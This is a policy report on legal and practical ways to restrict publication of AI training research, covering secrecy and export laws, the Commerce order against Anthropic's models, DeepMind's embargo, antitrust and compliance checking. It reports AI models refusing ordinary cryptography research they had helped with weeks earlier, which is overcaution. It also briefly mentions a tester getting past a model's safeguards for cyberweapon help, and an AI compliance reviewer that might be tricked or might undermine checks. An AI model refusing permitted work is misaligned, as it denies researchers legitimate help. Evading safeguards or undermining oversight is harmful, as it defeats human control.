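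*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would forbid anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, according to the sponsors' published summary. Companies that broke the law could lose their right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The summary does not mention publication, so if the bill passed, a researcher might still be free to publish a theory of how to build a system that it would be a crime to build.

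### Secrecy laws for bombs and inventions

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing, making or using atomic weapons is "restricted data" as soon as it exists, whoever thinks of it. The same applies to information about producing nuclear material or using it to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. People call this the "born secret" rule. Sharing such data to injure the United States or help another country is a crime. *The Progressive* is the only case in which a court has directly considered the rule's conflict with free speech.

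The Act does not cover methods for training AI. It would apply to a company if its model produced a new weapon design, but not if its researchers found a better way to train the model. Mark and Scher see the Act as a precedent that Congress could follow. They acknowledge that secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI, since a person can do some AI research on a home computer. Trials are also risky for the government, because proving that someone leaked a secret may reveal more of it.

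A "born secret" rule for AI would need to define clearly which findings it covers. Physicists could usually tell whether they were designing a bomb, but a student who finds a way to train a small model faster may not know whether it would help a frontier company. If the rule covered every such finding, ordinary coursework could become a crime. Limiting it to findings that work at full scale would mean that most of the restricted papers came from companies that already keep their methods private.

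Ordinary classification would not help much, because the president's rules apply only to information that the government owns, controls, or has had someone produce for it. But a company can agree by contract to keep research secret. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review. A frontier company that did secret work for the government might accept similar terms, but those terms would not cover the company's other research unless it agreed to that too.

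The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies more directly to private inventors. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can inspect the application if publishing it might harm national security. The patent office can then order the inventor to keep the invention secret and can withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. Inventors can ask for compensation, and those who break an order risk losing the patent and going to prison. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

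In 1978, the US government used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose secrecy orders on two inventors of encryption devices. The law depends on a patent application, and a company that wants to hide a training method usually keeps it as a trade secret instead. A company that wants to give its method away can publish without applying. The law could still stop an AI company from publishing a method it also wanted to patent, but only if officials noticed the application in time. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* explains that information in a patent is normally free of export controls, but not if a secrecy order covers it.

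### Export controls and the exception for published work

Export controls apply to information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's own country. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use.

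These rules have two large exceptions for research. Under the first, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology falls outside the regulations once people can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Putting it on a public website is enough. The exception also covers a manuscript sent to a journal or an open conference, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. According to an older set of official answers, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a scientist needs no licence to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal, because publishing takes the paper outside the rules.

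The other exception, open to both companies and universities, covers fundamental research in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers intend to publish. But research can become subject to the regulations once a company decides to keep it proprietary, according to BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*.

The law works almost backwards for anyone who wants to restrict publication, because export controls no longer apply to a training method once a company posts it on its website. If the company keeps the method secret, it may have to be careful about which foreign employees see it. An agreement among companies to withhold certain findings could unintentionally bring that research under the controls, since research loses its exemption while its authors accept limits on publishing it. BIS makes an allowance for researchers who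 voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review and follow the outcome, but not for companies that make such promises to each other.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

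The dispute was about how easily people could get round the models' safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government believed a tester had got Fable to help with a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public comment. Commerce had often used such notices to stop chip sales to China. But according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, an order this broad was unprecedented.

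Its legal basis was weak in several places. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted users from every country. It was also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and had said that potential access to technology does not count as receiving it.

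Commerce could reply that distillation lets a customer extract much of what a model can do. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed, because people can also recover source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that particular answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed for something like a cyberweapon. That theory could justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them.

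A legal software company sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that a few days later, Commerce dropped the Mythos licence requirement for a list of trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Both models were available again on 1 July. The quick settlement left the main legal questions open.

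The order has nevertheless changed how companies behave towards the government. The Center for American Progress argues that the order effectively turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system, since developers now know what can happen if they refuse to cooperate. In October the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

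### Whether the same power could reach a paper

The Commerce Department could not simply send the same letter about a research paper. An "is informed" notice adds a licence requirement to things that the export regulations cover, and those regulations exclude published work, which clearly includes a paper on a public website. Anthropic would have had a weaker argument that its models were "published", because customers could not download them and pass them on.

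But Commerce writes these exceptions itself, and it has already narrowed the one for published work. Some encryption software stays controlled even after it is published. So do computer files for making guns, if they are posted online and ready to load into a machine that makes the part. Commerce could try to narrow the exception further for AI. A file of model weights is quite like the gun files, because a computer can run it without anyone understanding it. A paper explaining a training method is much less like them, because engineers still have to read it, write the code and run the training.

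If Commerce extended the rule to papers, it would face the prior-restraint problem from the Bernstein case and doubt about whether Congress gave it the authority. A critic quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* already objected in June that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

Other emergency powers have similar limits. The law that presidents use for most economic sanctions bars them from controlling informational materials, as Harvard Law Review notes. Congress added this limit to protect the flow of ideas across borders.

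The order could still discourage publication without covering it. A company that depends on the government's goodwill to keep its models on sale might drop a paper after a quiet request from an official. If the official made no threat, the company would have few grounds to sue, and outsiders might never learn that the paper existed.

### A paper, a score and a set of weights

How much legal protection a publication receives depends partly on what it is. Suppose a company has found a way to train a model with half the usual computing power. It wants to publish the model's weights, a chart of its test scores and a paper on the method.

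A court would probably refuse to block the paper's publication. For the paper to cause harm, a rival would have to read it, make the method work, obtain enough chips, train a dangerous model, and then misuse it or lose control of it. The damage might be irreparable, but it would be neither direct nor immediate. Training code would probably receive similar protection because, as Mark and Scher point out, engineers read and discuss it much as they do ordinary text.

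Congress might instead punish people after they publish. That would avoid the special rule against prior restraints, but a law that singles out a subject still has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. National security is such a purpose, but narrow tailoring would be difficult because the law could send American researchers to prison for writing papers similar to ones Americans could still read from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

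The government would probably cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let it ban expert advice to terrorist groups, even advice on settling conflicts peacefully. The Court did not require proof that the advice would lead to a particular attack. Mark and Scher think the ruling could help the government defend limits on releasing models. But the case concerned people working directly with named groups, and the Court stressed that they could still speak independently. Publishing a paper that anyone can read is closer to independent speech than to working directly with such a group.

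The chart of scores would be even harder to stop. It contains no instructions, so the government would have to argue that knowing about a success is dangerous in itself. OpenAI's reaction to September's rumour suggests that such knowledge can affect competitors, but helping a competitor decide what to try is far from direct and immediate harm. If the chart appeared in an advertisement, the government could more easily act against false claims, but it would have less freedom to suppress true ones. These limits are a serious obstacle for people who think results attract more competitors than methods do.

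Weights are the easiest of the three to restrict. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what another person thinks. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) also argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that courts should treat language models as a form of pure speech, because they are made from expression and produce it.

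Although no Supreme Court decision settles the matter, Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include free-speech protections. Courts have required licensing schemes for speech to set clear standards, reach decisions quickly, let applicants go to court, and make the government justify any refusal. These safeguards come largely from a 1965 film censorship case, in which the state could lawfully keep out only films that the First Amendment did not protect. They would help to defend a licensing system for model weights, but they would not make it lawful to refuse a licence for an ordinary research paper.

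Even for weights, the government's legal power to restrict publication may be limited. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. In January 2025, President Biden's administration put the weights of advanced closed models under export control but exempted published weights. President Trump's administration cancelled the rule that May. Any control would also have to work before release because, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

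### Laws that require disclosure

A restriction would also have to be compatible with laws that require companies to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played in them. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

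None of this requires a company to publish its training methods. A company can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, though it has to explain in general terms why it did so. California separately requires developers to post a summary of the data they used for training. A federal ban on publishing methods could be compatible with these laws, but a ban on revealing what a model can do would probably conflict with them, because a useful risk report has to describe the model's dangerous abilities.

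In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, number of parameters, training methods and computing power. These documents contain far more than most American companies publish, but developers give them to regulators on request, and regulators must protect trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Under rules like these, a government can learn how a company trained a model without the company's rivals learning it too.

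Investors also have some rights to information. Publicly traded companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, must regularly report their finances and main risks. If they tell selected investors something important, American rules generally require them to tell everyone. Companies don't have to reveal their methods, and in 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone does not break the main rule against securities fraud. But a statement that misleads by leaving something out can break it. A company that had made a breakthrough but could not mention it would therefore have to be careful about anything else it told investors about its progress, whether or not its shares traded publicly. Securities rules already keep classified information out of public filings, which would solve part of the problem if Congress made the research classified.

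Companies can also use the First Amendment against disclosure laws, because it limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts used to be fairly tolerant of laws requiring businesses to state plain facts. According to an article in Lawfare, this became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring pregnancy centres to give certain information about their services. A company might therefore argue that the government can neither stop it from publishing a paper nor make it publish a risk report. The argument against having to publish a risk report is weaker when the report contains only facts about a product on sale, and weaker still when it goes privately to a regulator.

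### The European Union and China

European law protects scientific publication, but without such a strong presumption against stopping it in advance. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees freedom of expression and freedom of scientific research. Governments may limit both if the limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, examines restrictions imposed before publication very carefully but does not rule them out. A court would therefore weigh the danger of an AI paper against the harm of suppressing it, and the government would not necessarily have to prove that publication would cause an immediate catastrophe.

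The EU's AI Act would be of little use for restricting papers, because it regulates models and systems that companies put on the market and largely exempts research and development before that point. The EU's export rules cover technical information on a list of sensitive subjects, with exceptions for basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. General methods for training language models are not on the list. National governments remain responsible for their own security, so a secrecy order would be more likely to come from a member state such as France or Germany than from the EU.

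European export controls have narrower exceptions for research than American ones. They define basic research as work that is not mainly directed at a practical aim, which would exclude much of what AI companies do. They also have no clear equivalent of the American exception for manuscripts being submitted to journals. These narrower exceptions allowed the Dutch government to require Ron Fouchier to get an export licence for his bird flu paper. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court later set the judgment aside on procedural grounds.

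China's government has much wider powers. The constitution mentions freedom of speech and of scientific research, but courts cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution. The State Secrets Law covers science and technology, and officials decide what counts as a secret. Inventors must let the government check anything invented in China for secrecy before they apply for a patent abroad. Exporters also need permission to transfer technologies on a restricted list, which since 2020 has included some kinds of AI, such as personalised recommendation systems.

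China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators ask companies that serve the Chinese public about their training data and how their algorithms work. The rules exempt developers that offer no service to the public in China. They do not require companies to publish their answers, or to get general approval before publishing a paper or releasing weights. Chinese companies publish so much because their government allows it, and it could stop them far more easily than the US government could stop OpenAI.

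## What a restriction would require of companies

Company employees would have to apply a restriction to actual documents, often in a hurry, no matter who imposed it. Suppose a team at an American frontier company finds a way to train a model just as well with 30% less computing power. A training run that used to cost $100 million now costs $70 million, or the company can spend the same $100 million and train as if it had about 1.43 times as much computing power (1/0.7). If better methods save a factor of three a year, as older estimates suggest, the finding equals about four months of ordinary progress. The company decides to keep the finding from competitors.

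### Seven ways for a finding to get out

The secret starts to spread when the team writes an internal memo, so the head of research would have to decide who may read it. The natural rule is to show it only to people who need it for their work. A short list of readers is safer, but engineers training other models would keep wasting computing power if they couldn't read the memo. A long list makes a leak more likely and also weakens the company's legal position, because courts protect a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

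A publication committee would decide whether the team could present its work at a conference. It might hold back any paper that would help a competitor train a better or cheaper model. The committee would also need to specify when a delay ends. Some conferences make submissions public during review, so an embargo that covered only final publication would fail.

If a company used a restricted method in a product and published a report on the model, its product team and lawyers would have to remove more than the method itself. If the report showed that the model used 30% less computing power than competitors expected for a model that good, they would learn that such a saving was possible. The rule would therefore have to cover numbers that reveal the finding indirectly. A price cut is a weaker clue, since cheaper chips or a wish to win customers could also explain it.

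A patent would let the company stop others from using the method, but the application has to explain it well enough for another engineer to use. The American patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months. Patent lawyers would have to choose between a patent and secrecy before filing, unless defence officials imposed a secrecy order. If the company keeps the method secret, a competitor that finds the same method can use it and might try to patent it.

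A restriction that covered results as well as methods would limit what executives could tell investors. For example, an analyst on an investor call might ask why the company spent less on computing than it had forecast. A rule about methods alone would allow the finance chief to say that training had become more efficient, because that discloses a result but not a method. Under a rule that also covered results, the finance chief would have to avoid the subject without giving a false reason, because misleading investors is illegal.

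Open-source code may be the easiest place to disclose a restricted method by mistake. Engineers at AI companies contribute to public software for training models, such as Google's JAX, and a method might take only a few changed lines. Companies would have to check every contribution against the same rule as papers, but in hours instead of months. Scher notes that computer scientists sometimes work semi-publicly in shared code repositories and would have to stop doing so for high-risk research.

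Finally, one of the researchers takes a job with a competitor. Her contract and trade-secret law forbid her to take files or reveal the method, but she may use her general skill, and the line between that skill and the company's secrets is vague. She could steer her new colleagues away from the alternatives without telling them why. In California, where most of the leading American companies are based, courts enforce almost no agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. British courts enforce them if they are reasonable in length and scope. If the company sued, a judge would decide what she had been free to use, probably long after the competitor had started using it.

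Staff moves could easily be a greater risk than all the other routes combined. Suppose that in a given year each of the first six routes has a 2% chance of revealing the method by mistake, and staff moves have a 30% chance. The total chance of a leak is about 38%, and making the first six routes perfectly safe would only reduce it to 30%. However, a paper or public code reaches everyone, while a researcher who changes jobs usually takes the method to only one competitor. Care with publications can therefore keep a method from small developers long after a large one has hired someone who knows it.

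### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

Google DeepMind has already made some of these decisions. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind researchers, that the company had tightened its review of papers and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the report, says researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused to release some papers at all.

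The invented training method would almost certainly count as strategic. Open developers now take about four months on average to match the best closed models, so the strongest competitors might well have found something equivalent by the time the six-month embargo ended. The paper would then mainly help smaller developers.

DeepMind's reported motive was commercial. Three former researchers said it was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit, or that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Papers about models' weaknesses would do little to help anyone train a better model, but customers and safety researchers would want to read them. A committee that can block dangerous methods can also block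 embarrassing test results, so a restriction that relies on companies' own review for safety would need a separate rule protecting publications about faults.

Some staff disliked the change. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher told the *Financial Times*. A former researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, complained that the company now cared more about products than about releasing results for the public good. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to research.

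Outsiders objected too. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI start-up, warned that researchers in many industries would lose access to DeepMind's work and that technology would advance more slowly. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* likewise describes private research as slowing the exchange of ideas between companies. Supporters of restriction would accept both claims and welcome the slowdown. Neither article measures its size.

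### Whether secrecy drove researchers away

Researchers who want to publish can leave a company that restricts publication. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026. Its share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

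These figures do not show that secrecy caused the departures. They compare years that are far apart, rather than the months just before and after the embargo. Many of the people who left joined companies at least as secretive. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost, the highest ratio of the four companies Nolan compares, although it keeps most of its training methods private.

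The ratio also depends heavily on how fast a company grows. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind and 152% a year at Anthropic. If a tenth of the staff left both companies each year, DeepMind would hire 37 people for every 10 who left, and Anthropic would hire 162. Anthropic's ratio would be more than four times as high even though its staff were no more likely to stay.

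DeepMind's staff gave Nolan several other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, shares in competitors that had not yet gone public, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Earlier in August, Fortune (2026) had reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates and that staff were fighting the company over its defence contracts. A former engineer said people who joined before 2023 had expected a research laboratory but then had to build products. The publication rules were part of the same shift towards products, so their effect on departures is hard to separate from that of the other causes.

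One of Zeki's figures does fit the secrecy explanation. Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year but 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, which an embargo on generative AI should affect less. But competitors are also keenest to hire language-model specialists, which could also explain the difference. A better test would be whether researchers whose papers DeepMind delayed left sooner than colleagues in the same field whose papers it released.

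Secrecy can damage a researcher's career, whatever happened at DeepMind. Researchers use publications to show outsiders what they can do. The people who found the 30% saving could not mention it when they applied for another job, and a university might see only a gap of several years in their publications. The company could offer them more money, credit among colleagues or a dated record that they could publish later, but a competitor that suspected they knew something valuable might outbid it. A ban on papers could make such knowledge scarcer, and so lead more staff to change companies and take it with them.

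### What the cryptography announcement gave away

A company can also announce a finding but withhold the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 with the weaknesses in internet cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had been discussing such work privately with the US government since the summer. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. VandeHei writes that the government asked them to pause the work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause.

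That secret held for months, but a separate finding got out much faster. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind some newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how rumours spread before Anthropic published. *Nature* ran a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Then a cryptic social media post pointed to the website of a new group of respected cryptographers who would assess such findings, and many took the group's existence as a sign of disaster. Vague posts by employees had added to the clues, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*.

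When Anthropic published the results on 30 November, the group found no practical break in any standard in use. Careful review of a sensitive finding usually requires outside experts, and in this case showing it to only a few of them seems to have started rumours. A committee reviewing unpublished training methods would face the same problem, although a cheaper way to train a model would alarm fewer people.

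Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm in their joint announcement on 5 December, but the details they gave provide a competitor or a hostile government with more reason to search for the weaknesses and narrow down where to look. The companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics, which rules out ordinary software mistakes. They had found them separately, so the discovery was not a fluke. They had used unreleased models, which suggests that anyone with a model somewhat better than today's public ones might repeat the discovery. They also said the newer standards use different mathematics without these weaknesses, which suggests that the flaws are in the older systems those standards will replace.

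The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. They gave no reason, but a date might show outsiders which generation of model had been good enough for the discovery.

Ordinary users learned too little to judge the danger. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that people online responded with increasingly dire speculation. Some feared that RSA was completely broken, or that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies issued their joint statement only after a week of such speculation. An announcement without details can therefore frighten ordinary users and encourage people it should not help.

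The cryptography warning at least gave people a reason to change their systems, but nobody needs to defend a system against a training method that saves 30%. A government that limits training runs by computing power would want to know about the method, but the company could tell officials privately. Announcing the saving publicly would mostly inform investors and competitors.

### Why one company would not do this alone

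A company that withholds research on its own bears all the harm to its recruitment and reputation, while everyone shares any benefit from slower progress. Suppose withholding research costs each of five companies $10 million a year, and each company that does so slows progress enough to be worth $6 million a year to each of the five. A company acting alone pays $10 million and gains $6 million. If all five act, each still pays $10 million but gains $30 million.

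Yet each company would do even better by publishing while the other four did not, since it would gain $24 million and pay nothing. The companies would therefore need an agreement and a way to tell when one of them broke it. In practice, withholding methods, which companies already tend to hide, would cost them much less than withholding results, which they use to attract investors and customers.

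### What competition law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, almost automatically, and judge most others by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

AI companies are already being sued over something similar to a publication restriction. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest American AI developers endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The plaintiffs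 want an injunction and three times their losses.

The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

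An agreement to withhold papers would be easier to defend legally than an agreement to slow down products, because customers do not buy the papers and each company could keep improving its models. But it could still harm competition if its main effect was to keep small developers from catching up with large ones. To decide which findings to withhold, the companies might also have to share unpublished work, and exchanging sensitive information with rivals carries its own legal risk. Researchers could still take findings with them when they changed jobs, and the companies could not legally prevent this by agreeing not to hire each other's researchers. In 2010, Google, Apple and four other technology companies settled a government case over agreements not to recruit one another's staff.

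A safety motive may not help companies much under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition-law experts, cites the case as a reason officials should not trade competition for safety. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption for AI companies, but many thought official guidance would be useful. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

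Companies have little current guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines in 2000. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, these covered research agreements and exchanges of information, and described some arrangements that the agencies would not normally challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024, which the FTC says left industry without guidance in an important area. In 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover.

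A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for one that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also questioned whether companies are sincere in seeking safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

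Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. For example, the companies could describe a narrow publication agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this, though such a letter would not stop consumers from suing. An informal request from officials would not normally protect the companies either, which is one reason they might prefer a clear legal order.

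### Researchers outside the agreement

Even a lawful agreement would bind only its members. Suppose ten outside groups are working on problems close to the 30% method, and each has an independent 10% chance of finding and publishing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. After that, withholding the method would no longer keep it from anyone, so a sensible agreement would release its members once an outsider had published it.

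A university could plausibly make such a discovery, but could rarely test it in a very large model. Once the university published the method, the frontier company's only remaining secret would be that it had worked at that scale.

If American companies alone stopped publishing, they could still read papers from DeepSeek and Moonshot while giving less in return. But academics and smaller companies everywhere would probably build more on Chinese models and methods, because those would be the ones they could study. Chinese companies might also respond by publishing less, which would spread the restriction without an agreement.

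Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argues against trying to contain discoveries in this way (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure of weaknesses in systems people rely on, but distinguishes this from slowing research. She writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within a few AI companies or one country. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that. Her argument applies less fully to AI training, where outsiders need many more chips to use a discovery.

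Companies can also restrict university research without limiting anyone's right to publish, because academics increasingly use the companies' models to do their work. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Grubbs (2026) reports that AI models had begun refusing to help some of his colleagues with ordinary cryptography research, including tasks they would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic announced sweeping new limits of this kind while he was writing. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears a catastrophe for public research. If companies set similar limits on research into AI training, universities would have less to publish, though they could get around the limits by using Chinese open-weight models.

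### Checking that companies comply

A rule against publishing is fairly easy to check, since anyone can look for papers and code, but a rule against the research itself is much harder to check. In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 measures that governments might use to check compliance with an international ban on some kinds of AI research. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five with the use of known chips, and three with stopping dangerous knowledge or models from spreading. Scher counts five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, as useful support rather than verification in the usual sense.

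Under pre-publication review, a company would send its results to inspectors before releasing them. The inspectors, perhaps using software for the first reading, would decide whether the work fell into a forbidden category. The 30% method would be hard to classify under a rule like the one in the draft treaty on superintelligence, which covers methods that greatly reduce the computing needed. A single saving of 30% may not seem great, but four of them, if their effects multiplied, would cut the computing needed by about three-quarters. Reviewers would therefore have to consider how a finding combines with earlier ones. They would see only what the company sent them, so this kind of review can't catch a company that uses a forbidden method and doesn't report it.

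Resident auditors, working full-time inside the company, would see more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors like this at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors could attend meetings, question staff and compare what managers said with what engineers were doing. They would have a fair chance of hearing about the 30% saving, because people would want to use it in the next big training run. But they would then know the secret too, and might take it to another employer.

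With automated code review, an AI system would read the company's code, experiment records and research documents, and report only possible violations. Human inspectors would not have to see the rest, which would help protect trade secrets. Scher sees two main difficulties. Inspectors would have to be sure that the review covered all the code every time, and that the AI reviewer was competent, hard to trick and not trying to undermine the checks.

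Even an accurate automated reviewer would raise many false alarms. If a company ran 10,000 experiments a month and 10 of them broke the rules, a system that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of permitted experiments would report 9 real cases and about 100 false ones. Inspectors could not review all 10,000 experiments, but they could probably read about 110 reports a month, so automation would help a great deal despite the errors.

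None of this would help with an experiment that inspectors don't know about. Eight H100 chips were enough for many of the advances that Barnett studied. That is 0.008% of the chips in a company that has 100,000. Outside a company, they could be in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. An engineer could also run a forbidden test as part of a permitted one, and the only evidence of a promising result might be a few numbers in a notebook.

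Inspectors have a better chance of detecting the finding when somebody tries to use it. A full-scale training run needs a large data centre, and governments could require the centre's owner to submit the code for review. If the code contained an undeclared training method, inspectors could ask where it came from. They could also test finished models for improvements that the permitted methods and computing power do not explain, although nobody can yet predict a model's abilities accurately enough for such a test to prove a violation. These checks would not prevent a small team from discovering the 30% method, but they could make it hard to use on the largest monitored machines.

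Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. As a precedent, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010. Companies could also require several employees from different divisions to sign statements that they know of no forbidden research. This would be cheap but would do little against people willing to lie. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

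Scher acknowledges that monitoring researchers' computers, interviewing them and searching their homes would give a government powerful tools for suppressing legitimate work or political opponents. A rule that only required companies to delay papers would need none of these measures, which is a practical argument for the weaker restriction.

Monitoring people will also become less useful if AI systems take over the research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people now have relevant skills, few enough for governments to track many of them. But a secret data centre could use AI systems to do the research without hiring anyone inspectors were watching.
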